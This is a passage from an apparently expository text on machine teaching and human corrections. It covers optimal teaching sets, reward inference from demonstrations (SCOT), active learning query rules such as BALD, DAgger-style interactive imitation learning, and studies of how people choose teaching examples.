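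These two examples are enough however many features there are. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001, but two points still determine the flat boundary midway between them. However, Liu and Zhu let the teacher construct any input. An overseer who has to pick from existing emails will rarely find two that differ in exactly the right direction across 1,000 features.

The optimal example can also have an exaggerated label. Suppose a ridge learner with no offset and λ = 1 should learn to multiply its input by 3. Given the input 3 with the correct label 9, it learns a weight of only 2.7, because the penalty shrinks the weight. If the label is 10 instead, it learns exactly 3. A teacher who gives only true labels can get close by repeating the correct example, since ten copies produce a weight of 2.97.

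Examples that suit one learner can be useless for another. If the mail filter accepts any cut-off between a harmless message at 0.295 and a spam message at 0.305, its error is at most 0.01. But an SVM with λ = 0.02 learns nothing useful from this pair. It would need a weight of 200 to separate such close points by its standard margin, and its penalty on large weights rules that out. It ends up with a weight of 0.5, at which every cut-off between 0 and 1 gives the same total loss. By Liu and Zhu's formula, teaching the cut-off with this pair would take 400 copies of each message. If the messages are at 0.2 and 0.4 instead, one copy of each is enough.

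### From labels to rewards

Teaching a robot how to behave raises the same problem in a different form. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches demonstrations and infers a reward function that would make them the best choice. The reward for a state is usually a weighted sum of its features. Let μ(s, a) be the total of each feature that the learner can expect after taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on, with later steps counting for less. If the teacher chooses a where b was also possible, the weights w must satisfy:

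w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

A correction such as "go down here, not left" gives an inequality that rules out half of the space of possible reward weights. A demonstration of the best action rules out one half-space for each alternative action. The teacher can't narrow the weights to a single point, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, but the learner only needs weights from the region that produces the right behaviour everywhere.

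Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell is the goal, the top-middle cell is grey, and the others are white. Each white cell gives reward w₀ and the grey cell gives w₁, and the reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before. The teacher wants the learner to avoid the grey cell, so from the top-right cell the learner should go down, left, left and up, although the direct route is two moves shorter.

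There are five cells in which the learner has to choose a move, and in each of them the best move beats three others, so the teacher's policy gives 15 inequalities. Only two of them matter:

−w₀ ≥ 0

2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0

The first means that the reward for a white cell is zero or negative, so the learner gains nothing by delaying its arrival at the goal. The second comes from comparing the two routes from the top-right cell. The detour is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561)w₀, and the direct route is worth w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₀. For the detour to be at least as good, w₁ must be at most (1 + 0.81 + 0.729)w₀ = 2.539w₀. If the reward for a white cell is −1, for example, the reward for the grey cell must be −2.539 or lower.

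A single demonstration from the top-right cell is enough because it establishes both inequalities. A demonstration from the bottom row shows only that the goal is worth reaching and that grey is no better than white, so a learner could still conclude that the grey cell carries a two-point penalty. That learner would take the shortcut through the grey cell if it started in the top-right cell.

Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the region produce optimal behaviour unless all states have the same reward. This isn't quite true at the edge of the region. If white cells have a reward of 0 and the grey cell has a reward of −1, both inequalities hold, but standing still forever is as good as reaching the goal. Requiring the demonstrated action to be strictly better than the alternatives rules this out.

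### Covering the constraints with few demonstrations

In larger tasks, the teacher has to find a small set of demonstrations that together establish all the inequalities that matter. This is another set-cover problem, and Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), solves it approximately:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward and the expected feature totals for each action.
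2. List the inequalities that make this policy optimal.
3. Remove every inequality that follows from the others, using linear programming.
4. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting state and record which of the remaining inequalities it establishes.
5. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing, until none are missing.

The teacher solves the task only once and never has to train the learner on candidate demonstrations. Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 9 × 9 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was one choice in one cell. They compared it with randomly chosen demonstrations and with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the remaining weights.

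| Method | Choices shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Reward lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Volume method, most accurate setting | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |
| Random choices | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | none |

The volume method stops too early. If two moves are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the method stops even if there is more to teach. Random selection with about as many choices as SCOT left the learner wrong in ten percent of cells, but these mistakes reduced its reward very little. For a teacher who only cares about performance, careful selection helped only slightly in these grids.

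SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily. To establish all the needed inequalities, it uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the largest number of needed inequalities that one demonstration can establish. This factor grows logarithmically with m and is 3.6 for m = 20. Brown and Niekum claim a factor of 1 − 1/e, but that applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed. In that case, the greedy method establishes at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as many inequalities as the best set of that size.

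In the experiment, one choice among four moves establishes at most three inequalities, so the factor is 1.83. The smallest sufficient sets therefore contained at least 17.16/1.83 = 9.4 choices on average, which confirms that the volume method's 8.5 were too few.

A learner that knows its teacher chooses demonstrations carefully can get more from each one, much as in recursive teaching. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL does this by checking, for each candidate reward function, whether the demonstrations would be optimal and about as informative as the ones SCOT would choose for that reward. A candidate becomes less likely if a much more informative demonstration was available. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. However, SCOT supplied the demonstrations, so BIO-IRL was right to assume a careful teacher. With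 a careless teacher, it would wrongly treat the absence of better demonstrations as evidence against a reward function.

### Learners that copy behaviour

In behaviour cloning, the learner copies the teacher's choices directly, without using a reward function. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) study a learner that scores each action a in state s as w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the action's features in that state, and picks the highest-scoring action. A demonstration of a in state s means that w · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b. These constraints are half-spaces again, but the inequalities are strict, and the features describe only the current choice, not its later consequences.

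One of their examples is a game with six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four types of diamond, each with a different number of edges. The player must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible boards with at least one diamond. The learner scores each slot using two weights, one for its position and one for its number of edges.

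Two boards are enough to teach the rule. On the first, the best diamond is in slot 1, and slot 6 has a diamond with one fewer edge. Choosing slot 1 shows that one extra edge outweighs five positions, so the weight on edges is more than five times the weight on position. On the second board, two diamonds tie and the teacher takes the one on the right, which shows that the weight on position is positive. These two facts determine the choice on every other board. No single board could establish both, because a tie never leads to the choice of slot 1.

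With two features, at most two inequalities can matter, as in the grey-cell example. With three or more, any number can matter, and Bharti and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of demonstrations is then NP-hard. Like SCOT, their algorithm uses linear programming to discard redundant inequalities and a greedy method to cover the rest, which again guarantees a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. It can do much better in practice, and found a set of the smallest size in every instance they tried from a family of three-feature problems for which that size is known.

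Both methods need demonstrations without mistakes and features that can express the target. If the teacher takes the wrong diamond once, there may be no weights that fit all the demonstrations. The same can happen if the real rule depends on something the features leave out, such as a diamond's colour.

### Teaching one step at a time

The teachers so far hand over all their examples at once, and the learner trains on them until it is done. Many learners instead adjust their weights a little after each example, and the order and strength of the examples then matter. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, analyse a learner that uses gradient descent. After each example, it subtracts η times the gradient g of the loss from its weights, where η is now the learning rate. Its squared distance from the target then becomes:

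‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η (w − w*) · g

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and (w − w*) · g its usefulness. At each step, the teacher picks the example that minimizes η² times the difficulty minus 2η times the usefulness.

Suppose again that the learner should multiply its input by 3. It starts with a weight of 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1, a squared-error loss and no penalty on its weight. Each example with input x and the correct label 3x multiplies the weight's error by 1 − 0.1x². With x = 1, the error shrinks by 10% per step, and the learner needs 55 examples to get within 0.01 of the target weight. With x = 2, it needs 12. With x = √10 ≈ 3.16, it needs one. With x = 5, the learner overshoots and its error grows by half with every example. A larger input is more useful but also more difficult, and beyond a certain point the difficulty outweighs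 the usefulness.

This trade-off often favours easy examples at first and harder ones later. When the learner is far from the target, the gradients are usually large, so it is more likely to overshoot. The gradients are small once it gets close, and the teacher can concentrate on examples that correct the remaining error. Liu and colleagues point out that this resembles curriculum learning, which also moves from easy examples to difficult ones.

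The guarantees depend on which examples the teacher can provide. Always picking the best next example could in principle leave the learner somewhere from which progress is hard. Liu and colleagues proved that a teacher who does this is never slower than one who picks at random, provided that a learner that starts closer to the target always ends up closer after its best next example. Squared-error loss meets this condition when the teacher can use any input up to a certain size. If the teacher can also invent inputs freely, then for many common losses the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. In the example with x = 2, getting within 0.001 of the target instead of 0.01 takes four more examples.

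The teacher in these results knows the learner's features, loss, learning rate and current weights. A person correcting a large neural network knows almost none of this, so the formula is more useful for explaining why some orders of examples work than for choosing the next correction by hand.

### When it helps to watch the learner

Checking what the learner has picked up after each example takes effort, and for many learners it makes no difference. A gradient learner's response is determined by its starting point and the examples, so a teacher who knows both can work out the entire sequence in advance. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) proved in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that checking doesn't help with the version-space learners of classical teaching theory either. The best adaptive teacher needs as many examples as the best non-adaptive one, whether the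 learner picks any rule that fits or follows a fixed order of preference.

Chen and colleagues find that watching the learner can help only if its next rule depends on its current one and the teacher can't predict how it will break ties. For instance, a learner that makes the smallest change that fits the new example may have several equally small changes to choose from, and the teacher has to look to find out which one it made.

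Their main example is a grid on which the target is one or two rectangles, and the teacher reveals cells inside or outside the target. The learner prefers to keep its current number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible. Teaching is hard when the learner starts with two rectangles and the target is one, because the learner keeps shifting or shrinking the extra rectangle instead of dropping it. A teacher who can't see these changes may need on the order of n/log n times as many examples as one who can, where n is the number of cells in the learner's starting rectangles.

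People behave similarly. In one experiment with 215 participants, some first had to draw two rectangles, then saw new cells that a single rectangle could also explain. They kept two rectangles in 89% of these trials. The interface may have encouraged small changes, since it let people drag the edges of existing rectangles. Chen and colleagues then taught 200 people on an 8 × 8 grid. The adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples overall, but its large advantage over the greedy set-cover method came from when people had to go from two rectangles to one. When the target had two rectangles, the set-cover method did nearly as well. Watching the learner therefore seems most valuable when the learner holds an overly complicated rule that it can keep adjusting.

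In theory, learners of this type can also be easier to teach. In *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) constructed preferences that depend on both the current rule and the version space. They proved that the number of examples needed with these preferences grows only linearly with the VC dimension, whereas the best known general bound for recursive and no-clash teaching is quadratic. But the preferences have to suit the concept class, and the teacher has to know them. Mansouri and colleagues also note that it is less clear what counts as collusion when teacher and learner interact, and adapt Goldman and Mathias's criterion to that case.

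### Learners the teacher does not know

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's concept class can't tell which wrong rules the examples need to exclude. A harmless message scored 0.29 and a spam message scored 0.30 are enough to teach a spam filter its cut-off if the cut-off moves in steps of 0.01. A filter that can treat every score separately would learn nothing from them about a message scored 0.80. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* that a teacher who can't interact with the learner, and knows neither its concept class nor how it represents the examples, can do no better than give random examples.

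If the teacher can test the learner between examples and see where it goes wrong, Dasgupta and colleagues' method efficiently finds a set of examples that is provably close to the smallest possible. The method needs the learner to fit the examples it receives, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that ignores some corrections or whose concept class doesn't include the target.

Dasgupta and colleagues' method reduces the number of examples the learner trains on, but it may not reduce the teacher's work, because somebody has to know the right answers to the test cases to find the learner's mistakes. They apply it to shrinking a training set that is already fully labeled, so finding the mistakes requires no extra labeling. The result is an approximately minimal subset that produces the same classifier as the full set. But an overseer who has to judge every test answer by hand may spend more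 time testing the learner than correcting it.

Testing also helps when the teacher knows how the learner updates its weights but not how it represents its inputs. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a gradient learner whose features differ from the teacher's. The teacher gave it "exams" to estimate its current state, then chose examples accordingly. They proved that the learner still converges faster than without a teacher, and worked out how many exam questions and examples this takes.

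If the learner's features leave out something that matters, better examples may not help. Suppose the learner in the grey-cell grid can't tell grey from white. It watches the teacher take the four-move detour and tries to match the features it can see, which here means staying on the grid for the same number of steps. It can do that perfectly by standing still for two moves and then walking straight through the grey cell, no matter how many times the teacher repeats the demonstration.

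*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) calls this a worldview mismatch and measures it with the teaching risk, which depends on what the learner can see and on the true reward. When the risk is low, a learner that matches the features of the teacher's demonstrations is guaranteed to learn a nearly optimal policy. This guarantee does not hold when the risk is high, because a policy that looks optimal to the learner can then be poor by the teacher's standards. A truly optimal policy might not look optimal to the learner either.

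The remedy is to teach features before behaviour. The paper's algorithm, TRGREEDY, teaches features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the teaching risk, and then gives demonstrations. In experiments it consistently beat teaching random features and did about as well as choosing each feature by how much it improved the learner's performance. In the grid, the first correction would let the learner distinguish grey cells from white ones, after which a single demonstration from the top-right cell is enough. But the teacher needs to know which features the learner lacks and be able to add them.

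## Letting the learner ask for corrections

Unlike its teacher, a learner usually has access to its own current predictions, and it can use them to choose the cases it needs corrected. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) compares three arrangements. In human-initiated training, the person picks the examples and decides when to stop. In computer-initiated training, the learner picks every example and the person only labels it. In mixed-initiative training, both can pick examples.

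### Why asking can beat a human teacher

Goldman and Kearns showed that, for exact identification, a learner that asks for labels needs at least as many as an optimal teacher would give. Suh and colleagues point out that the same holds for any acceptable error. The teacher has an advantage because it already knows what the learner has to search for.

Few people teach optimally, however. Suh and colleagues recruited 481 people online to teach a simulated robot which car prices to accept. Some taught it an upper limit of $19,000 on a scale from $10,000 to $30,000. Others taught it a range from $1,260 to $1,360 on a scale from $500 to $1,500. The first task can be taught with two examples and the second with four, while the robot needed 14 and 26 labels when it chose the questions. But the robot keeps asking until only one rule is left, and when people chose all the examples themselves, 15 of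 38 in the first task and 22 of 37 in the second stopped before the robot could identify the rule.

Answering the robot's questions also took less time than the label counts suggest. In the range task, people spent about 63 seconds answering questions and 56.5 seconds choosing their own examples. Labelling a given price is much quicker than thinking of a useful one.

### Rules for choosing a question

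The simplest rule is to ask about the case whose label is most uncertain. If the learner assigns probability p to spam, its uncertainty is the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at one bit when p = 0.5. If a mail filter assigns equal probability to every cut-off in its version space, it is most uncertain about a message in the middle, so this rule produces the halving search.

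Another rule is to train several models on the same labels and ask about the case they disagree on most, because a case they all agree on can't help the learner choose between them.

Expected information gain combines these ideas. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews research on correcting software that outlines objects in images, and describes a widely used version called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

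gain(x) = H(average prediction for x) − average of H(each model's prediction for x)

Suppose the models' average prediction for each of three messages is a 50% chance of spam, so entropy alone would rank the messages equally. For the first message, half of the models give a 100% chance of spam and the other half give 0%, so a label would provide one bit of information about which models are right. For the second, half give 90% and half give 10%, and a label would provide 0.53 bits. For the third, every model gives 50%, and a label would provide none. People may disagree about messages like the third one, in which case another label wouldn't show which model is right.

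Scoring questions separately can waste most of a batch. Ten nearly identical messages may each be expected to yield one bit, but the first answer settles the other nine. A later version, BatchBALD, avoids this by scoring the questions in a batch together.

Two labels can also be equally informative about the right model but improve performance by different amounts. In Sporring's example, two labels each supply one bit, but one is for a pixel that makes up half of the evaluation and the other is for a pixel that makes up an eighth, so the first label removes four times as much error. Cohn and colleagues proposed a rule in 1996 that accounts for this difference, which is to request the label that should most reduce the variance of the predictions across all the cases that matter.

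Some questions also take more work to answer than others. CEREALS, a system for labelling street scenes, weighs uncertainty against predicted effort. In simulations, it reached 95% of full performance with 17% of the clicks needed to label everything, compared with 34% when it considered only uncertainty. But no rule is reliably better than random selection. Sporring cites XpertLoop, a medical imaging project in which choosing by entropy alone sometimes did worse than random.

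### Cases the learner cannot find

Asking helps little when the learner doesn't know where to look. In the price-range task, the robot first asks about $1,000, the middle of the scale, and then about the points that divide the scale into quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The eighths are $125 apart and happen to miss the acceptable range. The robot gets its first "yes" on the 14th question, at about $1,312, and needs 12 more questions to find the two ends of the range.

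If only one price were acceptable, the robot might have to ask about nearly all 1,001 prices. In general, finding a range that covers a share w of the scale can take about 2/w questions. When w is no larger than the acceptable error, asking is no better than labelling random examples, up to a constant factor. The search gets much longer in several dimensions, because the acceptable region can be small in every direction. Likewise, the learner may have to ask about every sender to find the filter that blocks at most one of 500.

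Noise also limits how much the learner gains by choosing its questions. Suppose even the best rule in the concept class is wrong on a share ν of cases, and the learner has to come within ε of that error rate. It must then ask a number of questions at least proportional to (ν²/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)), where d is the VC dimension and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first factor is 100, and halving ε quadruples it.

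### Letting the teacher start and the learner finish

A teacher can replace the search for a rare case with one example. If the person starts by telling the robot that $1,300 is acceptable, the robot can run a halving search in each direction. These searches take 18 questions instead of 12, because the robot no longer has earlier unsuccessful guesses to narrow the range, but the total still falls from 26 labels to 19. The advantage is much larger when fewer prices are acceptable. If only one price is acceptable and the robot starts from it, it never needs more than 19 questions.

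Suh and colleagues analyse a simple procedure based on this idea. The person first gives as many examples as they like, up to the teaching dimension TD. The learner then asks questions until it is accurate enough. In the table, AL is the number of labels the learner needs if it chooses every example, and B is the number of those labels it uses to find a first positive example.

| Who chooses | Optimal teacher | Teacher who gives an example from every positive region | Any other teacher |
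|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | TD | no limit | no limit |
| Learner only | AL | AL | AL |
| Person, then learner | TD | TD + AL − B | TD + AL |

Since TD is never larger than AL, a useless start can at most double the number of labels. In the experiment, the mixed procedure needed an average of 6.6 labels for the price limit and 13.1 for the price range, about half as many as the robot needed when it chose every example.

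The guarantee assumes that the answers are correct, that the target is in the concept class (or that the learner can allow for the noise), and that every label takes the same effort. The teacher also has to know where the positive regions are, which is harder when there are thousands of features. In a halving search, a single wrong answer can permanently send the learner into the wrong half. Suh and colleagues excluded 59 of the 481 participants from the analysis for mislabelling at least one price.

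For conjunctions, sharing the work this way can match optimal teaching. On the expense form, the teacher gives the two approved claims and the learner then asks about changes to single fields, so a rule about two fields still takes only four labels. The learner can't do the teacher's part, because if it changed many fields at once and the company rejected the claim, the rejection wouldn't show which change caused it.

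*Mixed Initiative Active Learning* tested this with ten people, who gave the first two examples and then pressed a button whenever they wanted the learner to ask a question. All ten taught the rule completely, using the fewest possible examples or close to it. Ten others, who had the button but no instructions for the first two examples, did not teach optimally.

### Agents that act over time

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 to collect corrections in the situations that a robot or other agent gets itself into and that demonstrations rarely cover. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, describe the algorithm, which works as follows:

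1. Train a first policy, or rule for choosing actions, on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent act with its current policy and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train the policy on the combined data and return to step 2.

The expert has to label every state, so an episode of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 corrections. SafeDAgger (2016) reduces this with a classifier that predicts whether the agent can act safely. When it predicts that the agent can't, the expert takes over until the danger has passed, and only those states go into the data. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger, 2019), a person watches the agent and decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger (2021) trains several policies and calls the expert if they disagree strongly or if a separate model predicts a high risk of failure.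 The user sets how often it should call the expert, and it adjusts its thresholds to match.

With HG-DAgger, the expert can respond to anything they notice, but has to watch the whole time. The automatic methods free the expert from watching, but only work well if they request help at the right moments.

### Errors without questions, and questions without errors

A learner's uncertainty is an unreliable signal of when to ask for help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give two examples from a driving simulator. In the first, the car in front of the agent suddenly turned right. A human supervisor would have intervened, but the agent's policies did not disagree enough to trigger a request for help. In the second, a more experienced agent asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

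Confident errors are especially hard to detect because models trained on the same corrections can all have the same gap. Suppose the mail filter has learned a cut-off of 0.30, and criminals start sending spam from colleagues' hijacked accounts, which scores around 0.05. The filter rates these messages as harmless with high confidence, so it never asks about them. It can only receive a correction if a person notices the mistake or if it sometimes asks about random messages.

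Too many questions also cause problems. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* reports that a constant stream of questions gives people a worse picture of what the learner already knows and often annoys them. They preferred to decide when the learner could ask. Their answers may also be less accurate. Suh and colleagues found that people mislabelled 4% of the prices the robot asked about, compared with 2.2% of the prices they chose themselves, and suspect that people pay less attention to examples they didn't choose.

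### Newer rules for calling the expert

Cai and colleagues' own method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM, June 2025), tries to predict when the expert would step in. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over when necessary. AIM uses these takeovers to train a model that scores how likely the expert is to reject an action. In each corrected state, the target score is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the agent's current action if it still differs too much from the expert's. Training also spreads high scores back to earlier states, so that the agent can request help before it makes the mistake.

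The agent calls the expert when its action scores higher than about 95% of the actions it would take in the states it has visited on its own. The expert stays in control until the agent's proposed action is close enough to the expert's. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions have a target of +1, so the scores fall.

The comparison below limits each method to 2,000 steps that need the expert's attention, including steps on which the expert only watches.

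| Method | Who decides on a correction | Steps with the expert's attention | Steps with the expert in control | All steps driven | Success in new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 2,000 | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | agent | 1,900 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM came close to the expert's success rate of 84%, but it used about twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger. It saved watching time, since the agent drove 5,800 steps unsupervised. Driving unsupervised is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

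The experts in these tests were trained neural networks that could take over instantly. A person busy with something else would first have to work out what was happening. Simulated teachers can also make corrections look more efficient than they are. Sporring describes RClicks, a model of where people click to correct an image, based on 475,544 real clicks. Software needed about 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality when clicks were placed as people place them than when they were simulated in the usual way.

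CRSAIL, a method from Firouzkouhi and colleagues (December 2025), lets the agent finish each episode without the expert taking over. The expert then labels only the states that are unlike those already labelled. A state counts as unlike them if its distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state exceeds a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, CRSAIL runs the first policy without any labelling and uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for calibrating such limits, to pick a percentile of the distances.

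In three simulated control tasks, again with trained policies as experts, CRSAIL made 3.4%, 28% and 37% as many requests as DAgger. It made fewer requests than ThriftyDAgger in the first two tasks, balancing a double pendulum and pushing an object, but about a third more when making a one-legged robot hop. The expert in the hopping task often fell over after a few hops, so a state's similarity to the expert's data was a poor guide to whether the agent needed help. The request counts exclude the 1,000 to 20,000 labelled states that each method started with.

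The percentile is meant to control the share of states the expert has to label, but in practice it doesn't. In the first two tasks it was set so that the learner would request labels for 93% of the first policy's states, but the actual shares over all of training were about 3% and 28%. Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that the guarantee assumes a fixed policy and interchangeable states, while the agent keeps learning and each state depends on the one before. Someone who can give only a limited number of corrections would therefore still need a hard limit on requests.

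Sometimes the teacher can't solve the problem either. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) studied a small language model that carries out tasks on websites and can call a larger model, GPT-4o, as its teacher after a failure. In one set of runs that didn't select which failures to send to the teacher, 41 of 87 calls produced no usable correction. The paper introduces a gate that decides when to call. It looks up similar past failures and calculates how often the teacher solved them, giving more weight to the most similar ones. If three past failures have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the teacher solved only the first, the estimate is 0.9/1.8 = 50%. The gate calls the teacher if the estimate is at least 30% or 35%, depending on the benchmark, or if there are too few similar cases to judge.

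Zhang and colleagues tested the gate with two training methods on each of two benchmarks. By itself, it reduced calls by 19% to 27%. Combined with a method for shortening the training examples, it reduced them by 22.6% on average. With the full method, the number of solved tasks fell in three of the four comparisons, for example from 50 to 46 out of 150, though they describe the success rates as comparable. The student may therefore have learned less in exchange for some of the reduction in calls. In a separate replay of recorded failures, where the student's learning could not affect the result, the gate took 45 calls to get 20 usable corrections, while random selection took an average of 56.6. The same idea could help with human teachers, who can't answer every question either.

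### Taking over before the mistake

People who choose when to intervene often do so late. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that a late takeover starts with a recovery, such as backing away from an object the robot has knocked over, before it continues the task. If many corrections start this way, the robot learns to make recovery movements even when nothing has gone wrong.

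An early takeover has the opposite problem. If the person always steers away in good time, the data contain no corrections for the dangerous states that the agent would otherwise have reached. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses both problems. The screen shows the agent's predicted path over the next ten steps, or one second, and the person takes over if it looks bad. The method then assumes that the person would prefer the corrective action to the agent's action both now and in the next few predicted states. In the driving task, each corrected action counts as a comparison in the next four predicted states.

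This assumption becomes less accurate further ahead, because the right steering angle now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent falls short of the human by at most on the order of √(e + p) + s. Here e is the remaining training error, p measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and s is the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and the states the agent visits. Looking further ahead lowers s but raises p. In the driving task, looking four steps ahead worked best.

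Real people supplied the corrections in one of the driving experiments. The agent succeeded in 76% of tests after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them controlled by the human. ThriftyDAgger reached 45% with 3,200 human steps, and the best of the other methods reached 46% with 4,900. The person still has to watch throughout, but no longer has to guess what the agent will do next.

Jiang and colleagues brought this approach to physical robots in November 2026. Their operators wear a headset that shows the robot's planned movement in front of it. With five correction episodes per condition, the average success rate was 70.3% for one type of policy and 76.9% for another, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for HG-DAgger. The two methods also train on the corrections differently, so earlier takeovers may not explain the whole improvement. Robots trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary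 recovery movements as robots trained on late corrections, which is more direct evidence that earlier takeovers help.

### What people leave uncorrected

Where a person chooses to make a correction also carries information. Sporring gives an example with two possible targets that differ only in a pixel outside the current view. The teacher always marks the first visible pixel as background for one target and the second for the other. Both pixels are background under both targets, so the labels alone can't distinguish the targets, but the choice of pixel does. As in no-clash teaching, this works only if the learner has the right model of how the teacher chooses, and a learner with the wrong model will draw false conclusions even though the labels are correct.

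Jiang and colleagues make a more modest inference. While the operator is in control, the headset keeps showing what the robot would do, and the method counts each of these plans as rejected. When the operator hands back control, the method treats the latest plan as accepted and doesn't train against it. This inference is fairly safe because the operator saw the plan just before handing back control.

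It is much riskier to treat every uncorrected part of an output as approved. Sporring points out that people may leave a region of an image unmarked because it is correct, but also because they overlooked it, weren't sure about it or meant to return to it later. If people mark only real errors, then:

P(mark) = P(error) × P(mark | error)

Suppose people mark 6% of an image's locations as wrong. If they catch every error, the rest of the image is correct. If they catch half, 12% of all locations are wrong, including 6.4% of the unmarked ones. If they catch one in ten, 60% of all locations are wrong, including 57% of the unmarked ones. The marks look the same in all three cases, so the learner can't infer from them how often unmarked locations are correct. Sporring suggests having someone check a random sample of unmarked regions. Researchers could then compare a learner that ignores unmarked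 locations with one that treats them as correct and one that gives them partial weight.

Approval also takes work, even if it isn't recorded in the data. In one annotation study that Sporring cites, people spent about four seconds on each outline they decided not to correct.

The corrected parts need careful interpretation too, because people often improve an output without making it perfect. Shivaswamy and Joachims developed coactive learning for this situation. For example, a user might move one useful search result up the page and leave the rest of the list alone. The learner treats the new list as better than the old one, but not necessarily the best possible. Sporring notes that the theoretical guarantees require the corrections to be informative, at least on average, and that arbitrary edits may not be.

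In *Learning from Partial Correction* (2017), Dasgupta and Luby studied a related case in which an expert reviews a learner's predictions and fixes only some of the wrong ones. The expert chooses which ones to fix after seeing what the learner got wrong, so the corrected cases are not a random sample, but Dasgupta and Luby still proved limits on the error of the resulting rule.

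## How people choose examples without guidance

Two examples, one just below a cut-off on a scale and one just above it, are enough to teach the cut-off. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people find this strategy by themselves. None of their 31 participants did, and most started as far from the cut-off as they could.

### Teaching a robot what people can pick up

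The participants, recruited on a university campus, taught a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They arranged cards with photographs of everyday objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then left the room briefly, supposedly so that the robot could study the order of the cards. When they came back, they held up one card at a time and told the robot its label, using as few cards as they felt necessary. The cards showing a building and a toothbrush stayed on the table to mark the two ends, which left 29 cards for teaching.

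The robot didn't learn; it only followed movement with its gaze, so that its behaviour would not favour any strategy. Sixteen participants could speak freely, while the other 15 could only say "graspable" or "not graspable".

| Strategy | Free speech | Labels only | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes first, then towards the boundary | 6 | 8 | 45% |
| From one end of the scale to the other | 7 | 7 | 45% |
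| Graspable objects only | 3 | 0 | 10% |

The division between the first two strategies is rough. Khan and colleagues sorted people mostly by whether their first two cards had different labels, and reassigned two people by hand. The choice of first card is clearer evidence. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object, but nobody began in or near the region where their labels changed. When asked why, most said they wanted to start with clear examples. People used about eight cards on average and up to 15, although two would have been enough.

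The three people who showed only graspable objects also explained to the robot why each object was graspable. Khan and colleagues suspect that these people saw no need for counterexamples because they felt they had already described the rule. That is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. Khan and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = 0.04), but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.23.

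### Why extreme examples can make sense

Khan and colleagues attribute the extreme strategy to the number of features people see in an object. A toothbrush and a building differ in graspability, but also in colour, material and price, and a teacher may think the robot has to work out which difference matters.

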